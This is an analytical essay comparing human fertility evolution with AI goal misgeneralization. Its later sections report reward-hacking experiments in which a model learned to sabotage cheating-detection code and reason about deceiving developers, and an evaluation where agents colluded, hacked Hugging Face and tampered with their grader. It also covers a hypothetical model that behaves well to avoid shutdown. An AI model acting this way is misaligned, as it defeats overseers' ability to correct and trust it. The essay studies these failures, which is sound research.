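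In an experiment testing the assumption behind this hypothesis, women randomly assigned to advise a daughter were more inclined to think that the right choice was the one that favoured reproductive success. That choice was sometimes to have a baby soon and sometimes to wait, so the women were not simply in favour of more babies. British survey data suggest that women with more opportunity for contact with kin have their first and second children sooner, though this doesn't necessarily mean that they have larger families. Colleran warns in a review that the effect of relatives on fertility varies greatly between populations, and relatives can have conflicting interests.

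Colleran's own fieldwork was in 22 farming communities in southern Poland, where small farms were giving way to paid jobs. *Social network- and community-level influences on contraceptive use* describes interviews there with 1,995 women, who had an average of 3.8 children. Nearly all (98%) were practising Catholics, but women of every age group had used some method of birth control. In *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) found that family size converged on a lower number as the average education of a community rose. The community's average had a larger effect on the decline than a woman's own education.

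The models of Ihara and Feldman and their successors predict this, because a woman who left school early can still pick up the norms of educated neighbours. But villages with more schooling may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as the jobs available, and Colleran acknowledges in her review that such group effects can often be explained both culturally and economically. The two explanations are hard to separate in these same communities. In *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality*, Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2015) report that wealth and status generally had opposite effects on family size, and that both effects varied between communities.

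Television offers a cleaner test because it can change people's role models without changing their schools or jobs. Brazilian soap operas, or *novelas*, showed families much smaller than real ones, and one network, Globo, made nearly all of them. Globo's signal reached different parts of the country at different times, so in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used census data from 1970 to 1991 to compare women in areas with and without the signal. Those with it had significantly fewer children. The effect was strongest among poorer women and in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that women stopped having children sooner rather than starting later.

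La Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the result arose because Globo went first to places where fertility was about to fall anyway. The names parents chose for their children also suggest that the soap operas themselves, rather than television in general, were responsible. The effect was modest, a drop of about 5% in a woman's yearly chance of giving birth, so it accounts for only a small part of Brazil's fertility decline. It is still good evidence that people will have fewer children after watching prestigious fictional characters.

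### High-fertility religious groups

If outside influence lowers family size, groups that restrict such influence should keep larger families. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, mostly leave school at about 14 and do without television. Their population grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to about 400,000 in 2024, doubling roughly every 20 years, with very few converts.

Large families and high retention explain this growth. An Amish woman has about six children, about three of them daughters, and around 85% of children join the church as adults. Each woman therefore leaves about 3 × 0.85 = 2.55 Amish daughters. If a generation lasts 27 years, that is almost exactly enough to double the population every 20 years.

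The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, have grown about as fast in Israel, where they are now nearly 14% of the population. Unlike most Amish, they live in cities and depend partly on government support, so farm life can't be the whole explanation. Haredi women have between six and seven children on average, and most estimates of the share of people who leave the community range from 10% to 15%. But their fertility has fallen by about one child since the early 2000s.

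These groups weaken the claim that modern conditions make low fertility inevitable. The Amish have access to American medicine and food, and they come much closer than their neighbours to the number of descendants those conditions allow. However, they are poor evidence that people want fitness, because their stated reasons for having large families are religious. A parent who cared only about passing on genes would not object to a child leaving the church if the child still had a large family.

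### Genetic studies of the number of children

Outside such groups, people from large families also tend to have more children, but the link is weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites a Victorian study of the British upper classes in which the correlation between mothers' and daughters' fertility ranged from 0.04 to 0.21. The link has not grown stronger everywhere since then. In France, it was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for the generation born in the late 1920s, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*.

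Twin studies try to separate the effects of genes and upbringing by comparing identical twins with fraternal ones. The usual measure is heritability, the share of variation in a trait within a population that comes from genetic differences. In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) put most estimates for fertility in modern populations between 0.2 and 0.4. Among Danish women born from 1870 to 1910, heritability was near zero before fertility began to fall and rose to as much as 0.4 or 0.5 during the decline. A gene that makes people fonder of children changes little when nearly everyone has as many children as they can, but it may matter a lot once people can choose how many to have.

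Direct studies of DNA find smaller effects. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) estimated that common gene variants together explain about 10% of the variation in how many children British and Dutch women have. Finding the individual variants takes very large samples. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* summarizes a 2016 study by Nicola Barban and colleagues, which combined data on 343,072 people and found only three regions of the genome clearly linked to number of children. A score based on all the variants the study measured predicted well under 1% of the variation.

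Mathieson and colleagues more than doubled the sample, to 785,604 people of European ancestry, in *Genome-wide analysis identifies genetic effects on reproductive success and ongoing natural selection* (2023). They found 43 regions of the genome linked to number of children or to childlessness. Some of these also affect the age of puberty or menopause, sex hormones, or endometriosis, a disease that can cause infertility. Others are linked to when people have their first child, which depends much more on choice. They found no gene for wanting fitness, and the theories of motive give no reason to expect one.

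Other researchers have studied which variants are spreading now by using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a score for educational attainment for 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children, and had them later, even after adjusting for how much education they got. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take a thousand years, although Kong and colleagues think the full genetic component of educational attainment could be falling two or three times as fast.

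In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) tested 33 polygenic scores in 409,629 British people. People with higher scores for earnings, education and good health generally had fewer children. Selection was statistically significant for 23 of the 33 scores, but the effects were small. Several average scores shifted by about 5% of a standard deviation between people born 30 years apart, and some of that shift may be due to emigration or to who volunteered for the study.

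The effects were strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and many reversed among women who first gave birth at 22 or later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest that this is because higher potential earnings make children easier to afford but also raise the income a parent gives up to care for them. The second effect is stronger for poorer people and single parents, while the two roughly cancel out for richer people. If so, a variant can become less common because it helps people do well at work, even if it doesn't affect their wish for children.

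These studies show that natural selection still operates in rich countries. They also add to the evidence against small families as a long-term reproductive strategy. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that people from larger families had slightly more children themselves (a correlation of 0.1). In Britain and Iceland, genetic variants linked to success at school have been getting rarer, whereas variants that help people earn more should be getting more common if people generally turned their advantages into descendants.

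### Will selection restore large families?

Since people from large families tend to have more children, they should make up a growing share of each generation. Collins and Page added this effect to the United Nations' forecasting method. If the number of children per woman follows a Poisson distribution (the pattern that independent random events produce), the average child grows up in a family with one more child than the average woman has. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation keeps 0.3 of that difference, so average fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation, or 0.05 every five years.

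| Forecast for 2095–2100 | Without heritability | With heritability of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| World fertility rate | 1.82 | 2.21 |
| Europe | 1.83 | 2.46 |
| North America | 1.85 | 2.67 |
| World population in 2100 | 11.3 billion | 12.4 billion |

The forecast depends heavily on the heritability. A country with 1.6 children per woman would need less than two generations to reach 2.1 at a heritability of 0.3, but five generations, or about 150 years, at the 0.1 that Tropf and colleagues' DNA estimate suggests. Collins and Page also assume that no new way of life will push fertility down again. They acknowledge that this could be wrong, and so far it has been. By their arithmetic, the fertility rate in England and Wales should have risen by about 0.1 in the decade after 2015, but it fell from about 1.8 to 1.39.

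Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) had already modelled that possibility in *Correlations in fertility across generations*. In their model, people inherit preferences from their parents but adopt lifestyles from anyone they meet. When a low-fertility lifestyle first appears, everyone whose preferences suit it adopts it, and fertility collapses. People who still prefer large families then have most of the children, and fertility recovers. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, each can attract people who rejected the last one, and fertility can stay low.

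*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) raises the more basic objection that a strong correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes doesn't prove that a population will recover. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in a high-fertility group, and p the share of daughters who keep the group's habits. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only if p × F is greater than 1. In one of the paper's examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom stay, so p × F = 0.96. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to the high-fertility group. Even with these recruits, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, although mothers' and daughters' family sizes remain strongly correlated.

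Arenberg and colleagues add that fertility has fallen in most high-fertility groups. It fell in 46 of the 48 mostly poorer countries they examined, and in all 16 groups of Indian women they studied. In the United States, religious women have more children than others, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

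These figures make a general recovery through religion or family tradition doubtful, but they don't rule out a recovery through the Amish, for whom p × F is about 2.55. Either p or F could fall by half and the group would still grow. If neither changed, the Amish would outnumber today's US population in about 200 years. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, because cheap farmland will run out long before then, and Amish families without farms may come to resemble their neighbours. A recovery therefore depends on whether at least one group can retain its children and maintain its habits for centuries, which no model can establish in advance.

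### Three ways to count culture

The simplest way to bring culture into the evolution argument is to treat it as part of the environment, like the soot around the peppered moths. A small-family norm can affect people's inclusive fitness, but inclusive fitness remains the selection criterion. On this view, a Brazilian woman who stopped at two children because of a soap opera is misaligned in outcome if she could have raised four. Norms can change much faster than genes, so some mismatch should be normal for any species that depends heavily on learning. This weakens Yudkowsky's account of a single late break with fitness.

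Another option is to treat norms as a second kind of replicator. A norm succeeds if more people come to hold it, whatever happens to their genes. Suppose a childless teacher influences 30 pupils, each of whom later has one child fewer than they otherwise would have. The pupils' genetic fitness falls, but the norm of having fewer children spreads. On this view, two selection processes shape human behaviour, so the premise that evolution shaped people by a single criterion is incomplete. But people are still misaligned with genetic fitness, and they may also be misaligned with the second criterion, because few want their norms to spread as an end in itself. Missionaries and some parents do, whereas people don't value relative gene frequency in this way.

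One could also combine genes and culture in a broad criterion, such as total influence on later generations. The teacher might then be a great success, but someone has to decide how many pupils are worth one child. Hamilton's weights follow from the chance that a relative carries the same gene variant, but there is no similar biological basis for weighing a pupil against a child. The teacher has done as well as a mother of three if each pupil counts as a tenth of a child, but has achieved almost nothing if each counts as a thousandth. This criterion is so flexible that it can count almost any life as a success, which is also a fault of Grace's proposal that selection favours whatever exists.

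The environmental view is the best of the three for judging whether people match what selection favoured in their genes. It keeps the criterion that shaped human brains, including their habit of copying successful people. The view of norms as replicators is more useful for explaining why behaviour drifted in this particular direction, and the two views are compatible.

A defender of humanity's record might say that the mismatch is temporary, because selection will eventually favour people who have more children. Even if that happens, today's couples will have scored no better, because selection replaces individuals with the descendants of people who behaved differently. A one-child couple in 2025 will have contributed just as little to the gene pool if the Amish fill North America in 2225. The defence works better for Cannell, who judges the whole species over a long period, because on that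 scale a few generations of low fertility could be a minor fluctuation.

A recovery could also change what people want. When sex reliably led to births, a strong wish for children may have added little to fitness. Now that people can choose, that wish affects how many children they have, so selection can favour it directly. If genetic differences in the wish are large enough and the conditions last, future generations may want big families more than people do today. That would bring them closer to the popular version of evolution's objective, but not to inclusive fitness, because this process would not make them want a niece half as much as a daughter.

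## Experiments on trained AI systems

Nobody can rerun human evolution with a different selection criterion, but AI developers can repeat a training run, change one thing and compare the results. These experiments test directly whether trained systems pursue what their training rewarded, and the answer does not depend on how biologists define fitness.

### The first demonstrations

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization is an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to play CoinRun, a video game whose levels run from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

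The agent might have learned to head for the wall at the end, or simply to move right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. One training run therefore produced two different stand-ins for the reward, neither of which involved the coin.

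Another agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it was usually short of keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. This resembles Kaplan's account of modern parents, who keep investing in their children's skills even though this no longer brings them more grandchildren.

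An agent can have the wrong goal without scoring terribly. In the follow-up experiment *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got it in 59% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, so the trained agent may have been running into coins by accident and avoiding more of the hazards. If so, its goal was misaligned, in the loose sense that a small network has goals, but the outcome was only partly misaligned. Its coin count was poor evidence of its goal, just as the number of children a person has is poor evidence of that person's goals.

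The CoinRun agent may not even have been able to aim for the coin. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved its performance. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only after it had made mistakes. If the agent does not represent the coin, it is more like our ancestors, who had no concept of inclusive fitness, than like modern people who understand the concept.

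Shah and colleagues found similar failures in other kinds of system:

| System | Intended task | Behaviour in new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained on short games | Collect apples and avoid monsters, using shields for protection | Kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
| Agent that never stops learning | Chop trees at a rate that lets them grow back | Cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time |
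| Gopher, a language model | Ask for unknown values, then do the sum | Asked "What's 6?" when the sum had no unknowns |
| Agent in a 3D world | Visit coloured spheres in the right order | Followed a partner that visited them in the wrong order |

The agent in the 3D world is closer to the modern reader of Darwin, because its inputs included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to notice that following its partner was a mistake. It followed the partner anyway and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing system, but they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization. They acknowledge that such examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

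Small changes to training often fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent, and the apple collector behaved well after training on games of 100 steps instead of 25. Thinking of the right variation beforehand is harder. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a stand-in when it is simpler than the intended goal or brings reward more often. That is a reasonable guide, but a complex task may have many such stand-ins.

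### Cheating and character in language models

The CoinRun agent apparently lacked the relevant concepts, but a language model probably has them, because its training text includes a great deal about what people want from AI systems. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment on what such a model learns from cheating. They first gave it documents that described ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, such as making a program exit before any test could fail. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that were vulnerable to these tricks.

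The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about deceiving its developers. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent on longer tasks.

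Part of the problem was specification gaming, because a program could pass the tests by exiting early. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that such a flaw in the reward can occur together with goal misgeneralization. The bad tests explain why the model cheated, but not the sabotage, which earned no reward in training.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with an instruction telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated on nearly every task, but the spread to other behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The same tests rewarded the same tricks in both runs, so the reward alone cannot have determined how the model would behave elsewhere. This comparison is stronger evidence for the weak conclusion than the 12% figure, which depends on the researchers' choice of tricks and tasks.

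Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero in a test that placed them in fictional dilemmas, although advising someone else is a rather different task. Training on stories about AI systems that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why.

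Kutasov and colleagues also tried the obvious method of training a model directly on cases like those in the test. The model's test score improved, but its results in separate audits did not. It had apparently learned something about that kind of case but little about good conduct in general. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought both methods worked.

Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, Jack Lindsey said in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This general assessment is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, since some kinds of training may carry over much better than others. It also describes a milder failure than the one Yudkowsky and Soares predict. A model can fail to learn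 patience as a general trait, for example by being patient in conversations but not when it writes code, without acquiring a dangerous goal.

Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks in separate environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. It also found that some agents refused or showed restraint. The incident suggests that many of the agents were pursuing a good grade rather than the assigned task, but Brennan and colleagues note that it does not show how they came to behave this way.

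### Small networks and a rule of conduct

Large models learn from so much text that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one part of their training. Brennan and colleagues avoided this problem by using very small networks. Each network receives a situation described by two numbers, which represent how much is at stake in completing a task and how much is at stake in following a rule of conduct. It outputs the probability that it will complete the task and break the rule. In 60 of the 144 situations, the simulated humans never reward breaking the rule.

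Some networks learned to predict which action the humans would reward. Others used reinforcement learning to repeat their own rewarded actions. Within each group, one network kept training on its whole history and another trained only on the newest example. After about 139 encounters with each situation, Brennan and colleagues tested how the networks behaved when the task mattered twice as much as it ever had in training. In a separate test, they continued the training but rewarded only completed tasks.

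| Network | Chance of breaking the rule at double the highest trained stakes | Chance of breaking the rule after task-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts rewards, whole history | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Predicts rewards, newest example only | 0.08 | Above 0.97 |
| Reinforcement learning, whole history | 0.69 | About 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, newest example only | 0.83 | 1 |

All four networks had the same information about what humans reward. The two reinforcement learners always followed the rule across the full range of task stakes in training, but they usually broke it when the stakes doubled. The reinforcement learner with a full history is the most striking case because it was the one that task-only training could not change. A system can therefore be very hard to retrain out of a rule and still break it in a new situation.

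Giving a network more relevant information did not always help. Brennan and colleagues added an input to one of the prediction networks that marked the situations in which humans never reward breaking the rule. When the stakes were double those in training, the network's chance of breaking the rule rose from 0.08 to 0.43. These networks are far simpler than a language model, and Brennan and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms operate in both. They propose repeating the experiment on a language model with publicly available weights.

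### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope, one of the main critics of the evolution argument, thinks evidence of this kind is far more relevant than human evolution. Like *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, his *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* argues that natural selection could shape people's values only indirectly, through a learning process and reward circuits such as those that respond to sweetness and pain. AI training acts directly on the system's thinking, so Pope compares it to human learning within a lifetime.

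Pope adds that we have much more evidence about human learning than about human evolution. Billions of people have formed values under slightly different conditions, and scientists can watch this happen, whereas humans evolved only once, in conditions that are hard to reconstruct. He estimated that roughly 60% of our evidence on how training relates to values should come from human learning and 4% from evolution. He later shifted much of the weight to results from machine learning.

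Human learning also supports the weak conclusion. People do not try to maximize the activity of their reward circuits. Pope points out that most would refuse to press a button that gave them the greatest possible pleasure but killed someone they loved. He counts this as a misalignment between human values and the reward that produced them. But his comparison suggests a less alarming outcome than evolution does, because people tend to value the sorts of things they found rewarding. For example, someone who grew up loving dogs would be unlikely to wipe them out after gaining great power.

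Pope's second objection, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), concerns the change from ancestral to modern life. He likens a person born into modern life to a new training run on different data, rather than to a system trained in one environment and tested in another. The CoinRun agent was such a system, trained with the coin on the right and then tested on levels where the coin was elsewhere. A woman born in Stockholm in 1990 acquired all her values in a world that already had contraception, so on Pope's account her behaviour does not show how a trained system responds to change.

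Pope also offers an explanation for the sudden growth in human abilities that Soares expects AI to repeat. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one. Before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than natural selection does. Pope argues that an AI developer could reproduce this jump only by building an inner learner with no reference to human goals, giving it billions of times more computation than the outer training process, and then leaving it unsupervised.

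Pope is right that the CoinRun agent and the woman in Stockholm are different kinds of case. But new conditions also affect adults whose values are already partly formed, such as the Brazilian women who stopped having children earlier once Globo's soap operas arrived. And even if every modern person is a new training run, their learning is guided by reward circuits that selection fitted to an older environment. This could still be a warning to AI developers, but about the rewards they design rather than the finished system.

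### Byrnes's partial defence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on neuroscience, develops that version of the warning in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). He agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He instead imagines Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests her design in Africa at that time, where it works well, and then leaves until 2025.

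When Ev, the imagined designer of humans, comes back, she finds people drinking cola, exploring imaginary landscapes on a screen and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Kaj Sotala argued that people still act on their old drives, in an essay with the alternative title *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*. Byrnes agrees about the drives but thinks Ev would still be astonished by what they led to. He leaves open whether she would be pleased, since she could have designed the same humans for many different final goals. Developers may be just as surprised by an AI system whose drives they chose with care.

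The surprise in this story comes from changes that humans made themselves. They had new ideas and built on the ones they judged sensible, until they were choosing among options that had not existed when Ev tested them. Byrnes expects future AI systems to do this too, but in early 2025 he thought that publicly available models could not yet do it to any significant degree. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures, but a computer can check a mathematical proof. Byrnes is most interested in open-ended progress in fields such as philosophy or business strategy, where no such check exists.

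Byrnes's argument limits what laboratory experiments can show. Researchers chose the new conditions in each experiment when they moved the coin, raised the stakes or wrote the fictional dilemmas. In Byrnes's scenario the AI system creates its own new conditions, including some that no researcher thought to test, so good results in the laboratory can't rule the scenario out. But the main evidence for it is again the human story, with a designer, Ev, added. Ev was absent for 100,000 years, a handicap that developers don't share.

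### Inspection and retraining

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) bases his objection to the evolution analogy mainly on this difference. No engineer could pause evolution, check its progress, add a test and change the process. AI developers can do all of this, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* proposes slack as a common measure for the dispute. Slack is roughly how much a system can learn before something corrects it. Natural selection allowed more than a billion updates between corrections, by Pope's figures. A developer who rates every answer a model gives allows very little slack, while a system that chose its own training data and changed its own learning process could have a great deal. This helps explain why Pope and Byrnes agree about much of the biology but make different forecasts.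 Pope has in mind today's closely supervised training, and Byrnes is thinking of systems that work on their own for long periods.

Byrnes doubts that tests before release can give much confidence, because an AI system may keep learning for years afterwards. He thinks supervision during use matters more, and admits that it would make the AI case very different from Ev's. But he expects companies to want systems that can act without a person approving each step, because an AI chief executive that could not handle anything new would be useless.

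The experiments support both sides of this argument. Inspection showed that the CoinRun critic assigned value to the wall, and a small change in the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But MacDiarmid and colleagues' safety training corrected the model's behaviour in conversations while leaving it misaligned when it worked as an agent, so anyone who inspected only the conversations would have judged it safe. Shah and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which a system has the wrong goal but can predict that developers will shut it down if it acts on that goal, so it behaves perfectly during training. They suggest examining a model's internal computation, since its behaviour would not reveal the goal, but a sufficiently deceptive model might learn to fool that check as well.

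Yudkowsky and Soares object that developers can safely test only AI systems too weak to kill them, so the results may not apply to the first system that is strong enough. Kraus replies that they do not explain why they expect that system to differ so sharply from the weaker ones. Developers can use each generation of systems to learn about the next if ability grows gradually, but they have less chance to learn if it jumps. Whether it jumps depends on how AI systems improve, not on what happened to human ancestors.

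### What an exact reward leaves open

The dispute over evolution's objective has two counterparts in AI. One is misreading a reward function, which is like equating fitness with number of children. Evidence can correct this mistake. Someone who thought the CoinRun agent was rewarded for speed could read the program and find that the reward was for getting the coin. The reward is also well defined in the test levels, because a coin in the middle of a level is still worth 10 points.

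Sometimes a reward function leaves the intended goal undetermined. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in mazes. When they then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time, so it had evidently learned more about colour than shape. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The reward had been correct in every training maze, but the target there was always both yellow and a diagonal line, so the reward was consistent with either goal. It is similarly undetermined whether people who replaced their DNA would count as successes.

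Brennan and colleagues' networks present a more practical version of the problem. The simulated humans never rewarded breaking certain rules, but no network had been trained on a task with such high stakes. Similarly, a person who would never break a speed limit to save five minutes might break it to save a life. If the training examples only involve saving five minutes, they don't determine whether breaking the limit for a dying passenger is a failure or good judgment.

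AI developers can resolve such cases by deciding what they want. Shah and colleagues distinguish the developers' wishes, the objective they use in training, and the objective that best describes how the system behaves. Evolution has no counterpart to the developers' wishes. The developers of the maze agent could say that they meant lines, add some red lines and train it again. But they can do this only if they notice the ambiguity, and often they will have no wish about a situation they never imagined.

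An unambiguous reward function may not help either. The coding tests in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment unambiguously gave full marks to a program that exited early, which was not what the developers wanted. Stating the selection criterion precisely, whether in biology or in code, therefore establishes what was rewarded, but not what the trained system will pursue or what anyone would like it to pursue.

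### Which conclusion the experiments support

The experiments establish the weak conclusion without relying on any claims about human evolution. An agent trained with correct rewards ran past the coin, and a language model that surely had the concept of honest work still learned to cheat and sabotage. This evidence is better than the human case because researchers can change one part of the training and see what difference it makes.

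This evidence does not show that we should *expect* catastrophe from a capable system. Researchers built many of the failures on purpose, simple changes fixed several of them, and Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over to situations quite unlike those it covered. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but it is one incident with an uncertain cause. The evidence also does not show that catastrophe is unlikely, since nobody has tested a system that could overpower its developers.

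Shah and colleagues suggest that researchers could list features that never changed during training, vary them one at a time, and record how often the system competently pursues the wrong goal. Researchers could then repeat this with larger models. If the rate rose with ability, that would be evidence for the strong conclusion, and if it fell, that would somewhat weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. Byrnes's worry would be the hardest to test this way, because the AI system he describes would itself change the conditions.
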